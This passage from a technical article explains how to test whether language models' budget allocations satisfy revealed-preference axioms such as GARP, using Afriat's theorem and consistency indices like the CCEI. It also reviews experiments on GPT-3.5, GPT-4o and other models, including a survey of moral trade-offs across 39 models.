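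The model's arithmetic needs a separate check. The experimenter can ask the model what 30 doses and 40 seedlings cost in budget 2, and have a program recalculate the cost of every bundle it chooses. Without these checks, a contradiction between choices might reflect bad multiplication rather than unstable preferences.

The experimenter should also shuffle the labels and the order, so that each good is called A, and comes first, in half of the conversations. Order affects people's answers too. In the French survey, Seror found that putting a question first raised its estimated share of importance by about 8 percentage points. Menu options also need shuffling. Several models in the moral survey chose "Option 1" in every constrained round, which had the same effect as choosing at random because the order was random. The prompt had used "Option 1" to illustrate the answer format, which may have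 encouraged them.

Finally, the experimenter needs a rule for refusals and invalid answers before the first run. Chen and colleagues left refusals out of the analysis. Wang and colleagues replaced invalid answers, including allocations that didn't add up to 100, until they had 25 valid ones, and reported how many they discarded. In the moral survey, Seror gave each model three attempts and then left the round blank. Leaving a round blank is safer than replacing it if refusals depend on the prices. For example, a model might refuse mainly when doses are expensive, to avoid giving up vaccines for trees. Discarding those refusals would make the model look more willing to trade than it is, so the experimenter should report the share of refusals for each budget.

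## Testing whether the choices fit any utility function

The experiment produces a table of the prices and the bundle the model bought in each round. To test the choices, the experimenter works out which of the bundles bought in other rounds the model could have afforded in each round. Below, (60, 20) means 60 vaccine doses and 20 tree seedlings.

Let pₜ be the prices in round t and xₜ the bundle the model bought. Then xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ, the bundle from another round, if

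pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ

In words, xₛ would have cost no more than the model spent. If it would have cost less, the preference is strict. If x is directly revealed preferred to y, and y to z, then x is indirectly revealed preferred to z, and such chains can be any length.

### Three versions of the axiom

- **The weak axiom (WARP)** is Samuelson's rule. If x is directly revealed preferred to a different bundle y, then y is not directly revealed preferred to x.
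- **The strong axiom (SARP)** is Houthakker's extension to chains. If x is revealed preferred to a different bundle y, directly or indirectly, then y is not directly revealed preferred to x.
- **The generalized axiom (GARP)** allows ties. If x is revealed preferred to y, directly or indirectly, then y is not strictly directly revealed preferred to x.

Ties matter for language models because they can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a dose and a seedling each cost 1 dollar, and a model buys 60 doses and 40 seedlings in one conversation and 30 doses and 70 seedlings in another. The model could have afforded either bundle both times, so its choices violate WARP and SARP. They satisfy GARP, because a model that valued doses and seedlings equally could choose either bundle.

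*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) explains that with two goods, any set of choices that violates GARP includes two that contradict each other directly, so comparing choices in pairs is enough. With three goods, a contradiction may appear only in a chain of three or more choices. Suppose a model has 100 dollars to spend on doses, seedlings and school books, and always buys whichever has the middle price.

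| Round | Dose | Seedling | Book | The model buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | $4 | 50 doses |
| 2 | $4 | $2 | $1 | 50 seedlings |
| 3 | $1 | $4 | $2 | 50 books |

In round 1, 50 seedlings would have cost only 50 dollars, so the doses are revealed preferred to the seedlings. Likewise, the seedlings are revealed preferred to the books in round 2, and the books to the doses in round 3. No two rounds contradict each other, but the three together violate GARP.

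### Why passing means that a utility function exists

If a utility function explains the choices, they must satisfy GARP. Each revealed preference means that the chosen bundle has at least as high a utility as the other, and a higher one if the preference is strict. A chain of preferences that violated GARP would therefore require its starting bundle to have a higher utility than itself, which is impossible.

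Afriat proved the converse, which is much less obvious. His theorem states that these four conditions are equivalent for any finite set of choices:

1. Some utility function explains the choices, and under it every bundle has a slightly different bundle nearby that is better.
2. The choices satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and λₜ, with every λₜ above zero, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of rounds.
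4. A continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains the choices.

The formulas in condition 3 are the Afriat inequalities. uₜ is the utility of the bundle from round t, and λₜ is the utility of an extra dollar in that round. At round t's prices, xₛ costs pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) dollars more than xₜ. Under a concave function, each further dollar adds no more utility than the one before, so uₛ can exceed uₜ by at most λₜ times that difference in cost.

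Dziewulski and colleagues get these numbers from choices that satisfy GARP by sorting the bundles into tiers. The top tier holds the bundles that no other bundle beats, and each gets a utility of 0 and a λ of 1. For each lower tier, they pick a utility low enough to satisfy the inequalities that involve the tiers above, then a λ high enough to satisfy the rest. A high enough λ always exists because every higher-tier bundle was too expensive in the rounds where the model bought a lower-tier one. Bundles in the same tier share one utility, which requires that none of them was strictly cheaper than the bundle the model bought in any round where it bought another from that tier, and GARP guarantees this.

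The numbers then give a utility function:

U(x) = minₜ [uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)]

In round t, any affordable bundle y has pₜ·(y − xₜ) ≤ 0, so its utility is at most uₜ, the utility of the bundle the model bought. The function increases with every quantity because all prices are positive, and it is concave because it is the minimum of several linear functions.

In the running example, the model had 100 dollars in each round. It bought (60, 20) when a dose cost 1 dollar and a seedling 2, and (30, 40) when the prices swapped. The second bundle would have cost 110 dollars in budget 1, and the first would have cost 140 in budget 2. Neither is revealed preferred to the other, so the choices pass. Both bundles belong in the top tier, and the formula gives, after dropping a constant,

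U(A, B) = min(A + 2B, 2A + B)

where A is the number of doses and B the number of seedlings. Both chosen bundles have a utility of 100, and no bundle affordable in either budget has more.

But U(A, B) = A^0.6 × B^0.4 fits the same two choices. If doses and seedlings both cost 1 dollar, a model with the first function would buy 50 of each, while one with the second would buy 60 doses and 40 seedlings. Varian worked out how to bound the choices a model could make at new prices under any of the functions that fit.

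Suppose the model had instead bought (20, 40) in budget 1 and (40, 20) in budget 2. Each bundle costs 80 dollars at the other's prices, so each is strictly revealed preferred to the other. The Afriat inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ − 20λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 20λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −20(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Condition 1 rules out a function that gives every bundle the same utility. Such a function would fit any choices, which is why it matters whether the model treats more doses and seedlings as better. Requiring concavity doesn't make the test stricter, because if any function that meets condition 1 fits the choices, a concave one does too.

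The theorem also assumes that the model can buy fractions of a unit. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a buyer who can afford only one item, picks one that costs 3 dollars over one that costs 2, and picks the other item when the prices swap. This violates GARP, but if the shop sells only whole units and the buyer values both items equally, neither choice was a mistake. Letting the model buy fractional doses and seedlings avoids the problem.

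### Running the test

A program can check GARP in four steps:

1. Calculate what every chosen bundle would cost at every round's prices. With 25 rounds, this gives a table of 25 rows and 25 columns.
2. In a second table, put a 1 in row t and column s if xₛ costs no more than xₜ at round t's prices, and a 0 otherwise.
3. Add the indirect preferences. For each round k in turn, put a 1 in row t and column s if row t has a 1 in column k and row k has a 1 in column s. This is Warshall's algorithm, and the completed table is called the transitive closure.
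4. Wherever row t has a 1 in column s, check whether xₜ costs strictly less than xₛ at round s's prices. If it does, the choices violate GARP.

Step 3 takes about N³ operations for N rounds, or 15,625 for 25 rounds, which any computer can do almost instantly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains that a program can instead look for numbers that satisfy the Afriat inequalities. With 25 rounds, this means solving for 50 unknowns under about 625 linear constraints, which takes longer but also produces a utility function.

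### Scoring the size of a violation

One mistake in 25 rounds can violate GARP, and few people pass a long test. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) found that only 20 of 154 people in an earlier experiment passed a test with 50 budgets and three goods. Researchers therefore also measure how far a set of choices is from passing.

The most common measure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). It counts xₜ as revealed preferred to xₛ only if xₛ would have cost at most a fraction e of what the model spent in round t:

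pₜ·xₛ ≤ e × pₜ·xₜ

Lowering e removes revealed preferences, and the CCEI is the largest e at which no violation remains. A program can find it by running the GARP check at a trial value of e, then trying a higher value if the choices pass or a lower one if they fail. For (20, 40) and (40, 20), the contradiction lasts until e falls to 0.8. Each bundle costs exactly 80 percent of the budget from which the other was chosen, so at e = 0.8 neither preference is strict and the CCEI is 0.8.

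The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of rounds that together satisfy GARP. If there are only two rounds and they contradict each other, the index is 0.5, because either one is consistent on its own.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, instead ask how much money a trader could extract. In the failing example, the trader buys each bundle for 80 dollars in the round when it's cheap and sells it to the model for 100 in the other round. The profit is 40 dollars on sales of 200, so the money pump index is 0.2. For a longer cycle, *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives the general formula:

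MPI = Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ

Here k runs through the rounds of the cycle, and the bundle after the last is the first.

*Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations* (Dean and Martin, 2016) introduced the minimum cost index. The index is the lowest total cost of deleting enough revealed preferences to leave no cycles, as a share of all spending. Deleting the preference for xₜ over xₛ costs the difference between their prices in round t. In the failing example, deleting either preference costs 20 of the 200 dollars spent, so the index is 0.1.

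The table compares the four measures on five pairs of choices from the two example budgets. A consistent model scores 1 on the CCEI and the Houtman-Maks index and 0 on the other two.

| Bought in budget 1 | Bought in budget 2 | CCEI | Houtman-Maks | Money pump | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (60, 20) | (30, 40) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (20, 40) | (40, 20) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (20, 40) | (50, 0) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.1 |
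| (33, 33.5) | (33.5, 33) | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| (20, 40) | (33⅓, 33⅓) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

The CCEI can stay the same when a contradiction becomes more severe. When the model buys (50, 0) instead of (40, 20) in budget 2, the trader's profit rises from 20 to 35 percent. But shrinking both budgets to 80 dollars still removes the contradiction, so the CCEI stays at 0.8.

The CCEI can also miss how common contradictions are. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) compares two shoppers over ten rounds. One has the same tastes in nine rounds and different tastes in the tenth, while the other switches between those two sets of tastes every round. Both have a CCEI of 0.8, but their Houtman-Maks scores are 0.9 and 0.5. A language model with a CCEI of 0.8 could therefore have given one odd answer or have no settled preference.

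The Houtman-Maks index has the opposite weakness. It gives the contradiction between (33, 33.5) and (33.5, 33) a score of 0.5, the same as the much larger contradictions, even though rounding alone could have produced this one.

The money pump index applies to a single cycle, and a long experiment can contain many. Echenique, Lee and Shum suggested reporting the mean or median over all cycles, but a model with one large contradiction and many small ones will have a lower mean than a model with only the large one, and so look more consistent. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: A Comment* (Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues, 2013) showed that the mean and median are too hard to compute for large datasets, but the largest and smallest values are much easier.

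Dean and Martin's index combines the number and size of violations, so a score of 0.1 could come from one large violation or many small ones. It also measures only the smallest change that would make the choices consistent, so it doesn't distinguish the second and third rows of the table.

The last row shows a problem with ties. Buying 33⅓ of each good costs exactly 100 dollars at either set of prices, so the choices violate GARP, but any reduction in e removes the violation. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) shows that such ties have zero probability if the experimenter draws the prices at random from a continuous range, the model spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on that round's prices and budget. Starting a new conversation for each round helps meet the last condition. Round-number prices like those in the example make ties more likely.

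Researchers often describe a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20 percent of the budget. For instance, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) write in *Ever since Ellsberg* that a subject leaves up to a fraction 1 − CCEI of each budget on the table. Echenique objects that money is wasted only if some goal could have been achieved for less, and it's unclear what that goal would be when no utility function fits the choices. He accepts a narrower reading, which *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends: for some utility function, the model could never have done better than its actual choice with 20 percent less money. This describes how closely a utility function can fit the choices and doesn't imply that the model lost a fifth of its money.

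It seems best to report both the CCEI, which most published studies use, and the Houtman-Maks index, which shows whether the contradictions were rare or frequent.

### How often would a random chooser pass?

Chen and colleagues estimated preferences only for subjects with a CCEI of at least 0.95, a common cutoff. But a CCEI is hard to interpret unless we know what a random chooser would score on the same budgets. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed simulating subjects who pick a random point on each budget line, and taking the share of them who violate GARP as the power of the test.

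For the two example budgets, the power can be worked out by hand. In budget 1, a random chooser buys A doses, with A equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and spends the rest on (100 − A)/2 seedlings. At budget 2's prices, this bundle costs

2A + (100 − A)/2 = 50 + 1.5A

This is below 100 dollars only if A is below 33⅓, which happens one time in three. By the same calculation, the bundle from budget 2 is strictly affordable in budget 1 only if it contains fewer than 33⅓ seedlings, which also happens one time in three. A violation requires both conditions, and the two choices are independent, so the power is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

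The random chooser therefore passes eight times out of nine. When it fails, its CCEI averages about 0.83, so its overall average is about 0.98. A model that scored 0.98 on these two budgets would be no more consistent than the random chooser.

More rounds increase the power quickly, because a choice in one round can contradict a choice in any other. Even asking the same two budgets ten times each would be enough. The random chooser would then fail if at least one of its ten bundles from budget 1 had fewer than 33⅓ doses and at least one of its ten from budget 2 had fewer than 33⅓ seedlings. The probability is

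(1 − (2/3)¹⁰)² ≈ 0.97

With five rounds of each budget, a random chooser would have only a 0.75 probability of failing the test, which is why experimenters generally use 20 or more rounds. On the 25 random budgets that Chen and colleagues used, 99.9 percent of random choosers failed. Varying the prices also tests the model's preferences over a wider range of trade-offs.

A test can catch random choosers and still miss a model that is erratic within a narrower range. Suppose a model spends a random share of its money on doses, but always between one third and two thirds. With the two example budgets, the model would never fail the test, because it never buys fewer than 33⅓ doses in budget 1 or fewer than 33⅓ seedlings in budget 2. With prices of 1 dollar and 1.10 dollars, where the budget lines cross at a shallower angle, it would fail about 18 percent of the time. To measure power against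 such behaviour, an experimenter can simulate choosers that draw their spending shares at random from those real subjects chose. Andreoni and Miller used a version of this method with people.

*The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) shows that adding outcomes weakens the test. When random choosers divide their money among many goods, they usually spend a little on each, so what a bundle would cost in another round depends mostly on the average change in prices. Around any cycle of rounds, prices rise on average in at least one step, which usually makes the next bundle unaffordable and breaks the cycle. In simulations with 10 rounds, more than 90 percent of random choosers passed with nine goods. In simulations with 25 rounds designed like those of Choi and colleagues, 60 percent passed with 20 goods.

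An experimenter with 24 outcomes could test them in small groups. Crawford and Tian found that nearly all random choosers passed a test with 24 goods and 10 rounds. When the test also required consistency within each of six groups of four goods, at most 7 percent passed. However, grouping the outcomes this way assumes that the model's trade-offs within one group don't depend on how much it has of the outcomes in other groups.

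Reinhard Selten's measure of predictive success combines the pass rate with the power. It is the share of subjects that pass minus the share of random choosers that pass. A model that passed all 100 runs on the two example budgets, which 8/9 of random choosers pass, would score only 1 − 8/9 ≈ 0.11. A model that passed 90 of 100 runs on budgets that only 0.1 percent of random choosers pass would score about 0.90, which is much better evidence of consistency despite the lower pass rate.

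### When the model gives different answers

At temperatures above zero, a model may give different answers to the same budget. The experimenter can test each run separately, test the average answer, or test whether the distribution of answers fits a random-utility model.

Chen and colleagues tested each run of 25 rounds separately and reported the distribution of scores over 100 runs. This shows how consistent a user would find the model over 25 decisions. But if every round starts a new conversation, the division into runs is arbitrary. The answer to budget 1 from run 7 could equally be paired with the answer to budget 2 from run 12, so it is better to regroup the answers into runs at random many times and report the average score.

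Averaging a model's answers before testing them can hide inconsistency completely. A model that picks random points on the example budget lines buys an average of (50, 25) in budget 1 and (25, 50) in budget 2. Each average bundle costs 125 dollars at the other budget's prices, which is over the 100-dollar limit, so the averages pass the test. They would pass on any set of two-good budgets, because a random chooser spends an average of half its money on each good, just as a consistent buyer with the utility function A × B would.

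Averages can also fail the test even when every answer comes from a consistent utility function. This can happen if a model answers as one of two characters, each half the time.

| | Budget 1 | Budget 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Character 1 | (0, 50) | (32.5, 35) |
| Character 2 | (35, 32.5) | (50, 0) |
| Average | (17.5, 41.25) | (41.25, 17.5) |

Each character passes GARP. But each average bundle costs only 76.25 dollars at the other's prices, so the averages violate it.

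A stochastic version of the axiom handles this case. It asks whether the answers could come from a model that draws a utility function at random each time and then picks the best bundle. Dziewulski and colleagues trace the idea to Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter, and cite Yuichi Kitamura and Jörg Stoye for the conditions that apply to budget choices. With the two example budgets, the condition is simple. Let q₁ be the probability that the model buys fewer than 33⅓ doses in budget 1, and q₂ the probability that it buys fewer than 33⅓ seedlings in budget 2. No single utility function can lead to both, so

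q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1

For the model with two characters, q₁ and q₂ are both 0.5, so it passes. A model that bought (20, 40) in budget 1 70 percent of the time and (40, 20) in budget 2 60 percent of the time would fail, because q₁ + q₂ would be 1.3. With a limited number of answers, the experimenter needs a statistical test to tell whether a total slightly above 1 is due to chance.

However, the random chooser also passes this test, because 1/3 + 1/3 is less than 1. Passing shows only that some mixture of utility functions could produce the answers, and that mixture may be so broad that it predicts very little, so the test of separate runs should usually be the main result. The stochastic test is most useful when a model fails on separate runs, because it can show whether switching between several consistent preferences could explain the failure.

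### Rules that pass without weighing anything

A model that always buys equal quantities of both goods will pass GARP at any prices. In each example budget, it buys 33⅓ doses and 33⅓ seedlings. The number changes with other prices, but of any two different bundles, one has more of both goods, so the smaller can never be revealed preferred to the larger. The utility function min(A, B) explains these choices, but it gives an extra dose no value without a matching seedling. That would be an odd way to value vaccines and trees, so the model is more likely following a simple rule.

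Several other simple rules also pass:

| Rule | A utility function that fits |
|---|---|
| Spend half the money on each good | A × B |
| Buy only doses | A |
| Buy only the cheaper good | A + B |

Chen and colleagues checked whether GPT-3.5 bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose. This check would catch a model that always bought equal quantities or only doses, but not one that always split its money equally, because that model would buy half as much of a good if its price doubled. They suggest that GPT-3.5 may default to an equal split when the wording is unfamiliar, since "50-50" is common in text about dividing things.

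Replacing the goods is a better check for such rules. If we replace seedlings with something the model should value much less, such as paper clips, and it still spends half its money on each good, it is probably not weighing the goods at all. A model that always buys the first good listed will also make choices that fit a utility function if the order stays fixed, which is another reason to shuffle the order.

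GARP also allows choices that are plainly bad by other standards. Suppose two assets are equally likely to pay out, with the same payout per unit, but asset A costs 2 dollars a unit and asset B costs 1. A model that spends its whole budget on A could have had the same chance of twice the payout by buying B instead. As Dziewulski and colleagues note, this choice satisfies GARP, and ruling it out requires a stricter axiom, under which the model must also prefer better gambles. Andrews proposes using such axioms to train models as well as to test them, but warns that a model could satisfy them all and still have terrible goals.

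## What budget experiments on language models have found

In 2023, Chen and colleagues ran their 25-round test on GPT-3.5-Turbo at a temperature of zero, 100 times for each of four pairs of goods, which gave 10,000 choices. They also gave the tasks to 347 Americans. About a third saw the original wording, and the rest saw one of two variations. One person in 30 received a bonus that depended on one of their choices, but the food choices were always hypothetical.

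The table shows the results for the original wording.

| | Two risky assets | Money today or in a month | Money for oneself or a stranger | Meat or tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCEI, GPT-3.5 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Mean CCEI, people | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| Runs with no violation, GPT-3.5 | 95% | 89% | 81% | 92% |
| People with no violation | 60.9% | 79.1% | 52.2% | 43.5% |

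GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in all four tasks. The Houtman-Maks, money pump and minimum cost measures gave the same ranking. The budgets could detect inconsistent choices, since 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated GARP, with a mean CCEI of about 0.72.

In a second check on power, Chen and colleagues built 10,000 artificial subjects by drawing each one's 25 choices at random from those that real subjects had made. At least 95 percent of the artificial subjects violated GARP when the choices came from people, but only 8 to 26 percent did when they came from GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 rate is low because the 100 runs were so similar that a mixture of them was nearly as consistent as a single run, not necessarily because the test had little power. The low rate also suggests that the model wasn't consistent merely because it copied its earlier answers within a conversation.

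### Nearly the same preferences for every pair of goods

Chen and colleagues then fitted a utility function with two parameters. One, α, measures how much the first good counts relative to the second (in the risk task, the higher payout relative to the lower). The other, ρ, measures how readily the chooser moves money towards the cheaper good. At ρ = 0 the chooser spends a fixed share of its money on each good whatever the prices, and at ρ = 1 it treats the goods as perfect substitutes.

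| | Risky assets | Today or in a month | Oneself or a stranger | Meat or tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α, GPT-3.5 | 0.508 | 0.504 | 0.512 | 0.501 |
| α, people | 0.618 | 0.513 | 0.735 | 0.583 |
| ρ, GPT-3.5 | 0.488 | 0.466 | 0.520 | 0.491 |
| ρ, people | 0.335 | 0.981 | 0.330 | 0.386 |

The runs also varied much less than people did. In the sharing task, the standard deviation of α was 0.019 across runs and 0.203 across people. This isn't very surprising, because 100 runs of one model are more like one subject tested 100 times than 100 subjects.

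Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5's preferences differ slightly from people's and are more uniform. But its preference parameters are nearly the same in all four tasks, while people's vary a lot. It would be odd for a chooser with real preferences to trade off meat against tomatoes in the same way as its own money against a stranger's.

The numbers point to a simpler explanation. If α and ρ are both exactly 0.5, the best choice is always to divide the points in proportion to what a point returns on each side:

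points on A = 100 × M / (M + N)

Here M is the return on a point spent on A, and N is the return on a point spent on B. If the returns are 80 cents and 20 cents, the rule puts 80 points on A and 20 on B. In a sample answer before the sharing task, GPT-3.5 gave itself 80 points and the stranger 20 at these returns. With the same returns, it chose 75 and 25 in the time task and 70 and 30 in the food task.

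So the model may have done little more than rescale the two numbers in the prompt to add up to 100. This rule passes GARP perfectly, because it maximises √A + √B, where A and B are the amounts bought. It also responds to prices in the right direction, so it would pass Chen and colleagues' check on price changes. But the four tasks in effect swap the goods, which barely changed GPT-3.5's choices. The parameters do differ a little between tasks, so the rule probably doesn't fully explain the choices.

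Chen and colleagues also told the model to act as, for example, a young child, an elderly person or someone with a college education. Neither the scores nor the parameters changed significantly, and α in the sharing task stayed between 0.510 and 0.514. They take this as some reassurance that the model treats different groups of users alike, but the result also fits the explanation above, since a model that only rescales the returns would ignore the persona.

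Temperature had little effect on the average scores or parameters. The main change was that more answers were invalid, 4.7 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and 9.8 percent at a temperature of 1.

### New wording and menus

In one variation, Chen and colleagues gave every price in points per unit instead of units per point, so 0.8 units per point became 1.25 points per unit. This did not change which bundles the model could buy. In the other variation, the model picked from 11 bundles spaced evenly along the budget line.

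| Mean CCEI, GPT-3.5 | Risky assets | Today or in a month | Oneself or a stranger | Meat or tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units per point (original) | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Points per unit | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| Menu of 11 bundles | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

Restating the prices and using a menu each cut GPT-3.5's score by about 0.15 on average. People's scores fell by only about 0.03 with the restated prices and 0.01 with the menu, so people could still follow the new formats. In the sharing task with restated prices, GPT-3.5 was no more consistent than a random chooser, and it tended to buy relatively more for whichever person was more expensive to pay. Chen and colleagues didn't fit utility functions to these choices, which seems right given how inconsistent the choices were.

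They suggest that the model may fall back on a "50-50" split when the wording is unfamiliar. Similarly, the phrase "all or nothing" may be common in text about choosing between options, which would lead the model to pick the first or last bundle on a menu.

To score as low as it did with the restated prices, the model must have switched between rules from round to round, perhaps because it sometimes converted the prices and sometimes didn't. The "50-50" habit alone can't explain the score, because a model that always splits its points equally passes GARP and would have scored 1. Always dividing the points in proportion to the numbers it was given can't explain it either. At prices of 1.25 and 5 points per unit, the model would spend 20 points on the first good and 80 on the second, which buys 16 units of each, and always buying equal quantities also passes GARP.

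Its sample answers are at least erratic in this way. The table compares how much it spent on the cheaper side at the same prices under different wordings.

| Points on the cheaper side | Units per point | Points per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Money today | 75 | 40 |
| Money for oneself | 80 | 100 |
| Meat | 70 | 80 |

The "all or nothing" conjecture fits the menu results better, because GPT-3.5 chose many more bundles at the ends of the budget line. However, the menus listed the bundles in order, so the two extreme bundles always came first and last, and a habit of picking the first or last item would produce the same choices as a preference for extreme bundles. The menus also showed only the final amounts, such as 72 dollars for oneself and 2 for the stranger, and not what each point returned, so if the model had been rescaling the returns, it could not do so with the menus.

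### Four later models

In 2025, Wang and colleagues repeated the risk and sharing tasks with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They ran each model through 25 rounds of each task 100 times, at the model's default temperature. Tracy Xiao Liu and Songfa Zhong worked on both studies and the prompts are very similar, so this wasn't a fully independent replication.

| Mean CCEI | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
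|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, free allocation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.980 |
| Sharing, free allocation | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.994 |
| Sharing, all rounds in one prompt | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.756 | 0.889 |
| Sharing, menu of 21 allocations | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.936 | 0.916 |

All four models scored significantly higher than simulated random choosers in both tasks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were also more consistent than the people in the 2023 experiment, while Llama was less consistent than people in the risk task.

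When the format changed, only the two small models lost a meaningful amount of consistency, much as GPT-3.5 had. Qwen's score in the risk task also fell from 0.980 to 0.802 when both returns were multiplied by 1,000, even though this left their ratio unchanged.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the progress from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o has eliminated the harm done by menus. This may be true, but they didn't test GPT-4o on a menu of final amounts like the one that GPT-3.5 handled badly. Their 2025 menu listed ways of dividing the points, and the prompt still stated what a point returned on each side, so a model could work out its allocation as before and then find the nearest option.

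The GPT-4o experiments also didn't restate the prices as points per unit. This is the more important gap, because the restated prices produced the lowest score in the 2023 study. We therefore don't know whether they would have lowered GPT-4o's score too.

The perfect scores in the risk task also need careful interpretation, because the prompt asked the models to find solutions that maximise their payoff. A model could follow this instruction by putting all 100 points on whichever asset has the higher return in every round. It would then score 1.000, but its choices would reflect the instruction more than its own attitude to risk. In another condition, Wang and colleagues removed the payment rule and asked for the solutions the model liked most. GPT-4o's score fell by only 0.004, so it was consistent without the instruction. But its choices could have changed a great deal without affecting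 the score.

In every condition, the models could see their earlier answers, so the high scores are only weak evidence that GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 would make compatible choices in separate conversations.

### Do specialist roles make models less consistent?

Studies disagree most about the effect of assigning roles to models. Andrews reports that *Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) found that assigning roles such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

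Wang and colleagues, however, tested 14 personas on four models in two tasks and found no significant change in consistency in any of the 112 comparisons. The personas included occupations such as mathematician, and the prompt described each occupation's duties in some detail. Wen's use of professional rather than demographic roles therefore doesn't by itself explain why the results differ.

The effect could still depend on the model, the goods or the exact description of the role. For simple choices about risk and sharing, Wang and colleagues' result seems more reliable, since it held for four quite different models and agrees with what Chen and colleagues found for demographic personas. But an "economist" or "biotechnology expert" could be less consistent in other tasks. A direct test would be to try Wen's roles and Wang and colleagues' personas on the same model with the same budgets.

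### Moral trade-offs in 39 models

Seror tested far more models, in October 2024, using his priced survey of five moral statements instead of two goods.

Seror compared each model with 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same menus. Two of the 39 models had a higher CCEI than 99 percent of their random choosers: Claude 3 Sonnet and an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Five more had a higher CCEI than 95 percent: a preview version of GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen1.5 110B and Mixtral 8x22B. The other 32 models were not distinguishable from random choosers at the 95 percent level.

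If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have passed the 5 percent test. Seven passed, so at least some models were probably choosing systematically. But one or two of the seven may have been lucky, and the test can't show which. Seror notes that every provider had at least one model that passed, but this is weak evidence that consistency is widespread, because so few models passed and each provider had several.

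Even the models that passed had low scores, the lowest being 0.333. The menus partly explain this. Each round had 521 affordable combinations of answers, and the menu showed 100 of them at random, so a model's favourite combination would have been missing about four times out of five. Seror therefore treats the scores as a lower bound on consistency. Simulating choosers with perfectly stable preferences on the same menus would also help show how good a score of 0.333 is. If those choosers scored only 0.4, for example, it would be impressive.

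Seror also estimated each passing model's ideal answers, which ranged from about 2.2 to 3.06 on scales from 0 to 5. The models gave the five statements similar weight. He interprets these results as showing mostly neutral moral views. But the menus started from all corners of the scales, so their options averaged near the middle. A model that chose largely at random would also appear to have ideals near 2.5 and to weight every statement equally.

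When Llama 3.2 1B could answer freely, it strongly disagreed with all five statements, giving each a 0, but the ideals estimated from its constrained choices were between 2.2 and 2.8. Seror suggests that the free answers may reflect self-censorship, and that the constrained choices reveal a more neutral view. But the constrained choices may have been mostly noise, since the model is very small and could easily have passed the test by chance.

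In his last analysis, Seror tested whether the models share moral preferences. He took 20 random rounds from each of the seven passing models and looked for groups of models whose combined choices could have come from a single set of preferences. He repeated this 500 times. Each pair of models landed in the same group between 24 and 48 percent of the time, averaging about 30 percent, and he concludes that the models have a shared moral core.

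This conclusion seems too strong. Choices counted as compatible if they satisfied GARP after the analysis shrank every budget to a third of its size, which removes most contradictions. Random choosers might often pass such a loose test, and without knowing how often, it's hard to tell whether 30 percent is a lot.

### More goods and newer models

The most reliable finding is that models are highly consistent when they freely divide points between two goods and the prompt states what each point returns. This holds for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and somewhat less well for the two small models. Both studies that tested temperature found that it makes little difference. The effects of format are less settled. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the wider set of revealed-preference results as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

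Seror's survey is the only one of these experiments with more than two things to trade off. Andrews argues that GARP may be a more demanding test in richer settings, where it's much easier to collect data from models than from people. That ease matters because adding goods without adding rounds makes the test weaker.

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), four commercial models divided the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. Compared with actual spending, all four gave much less to pensions and much more to housing and employment. These results show which areas the models favour when they set a budget. To test whether the shares reflect a consistent set of trade-offs, an experimenter would also have to vary what a euro achieves in each area.

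The models in the two-good experiments are also old, the most recent being the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models in 2026, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but had them pick single assets from menus instead of dividing a budget. Those models ranked the assets consistently.

The most useful next experiment is probably to give current models the same budgets in both wordings, units per point and points per unit, with a new conversation for each round. It should include at least one pair of goods that the model ought to value very differently, such as vaccine doses and paper clips. A model that made the same choices in both wordings, but different choices for different goods, would pass the two checks that GPT-3.5 did worst on.

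## Estimating the utilities

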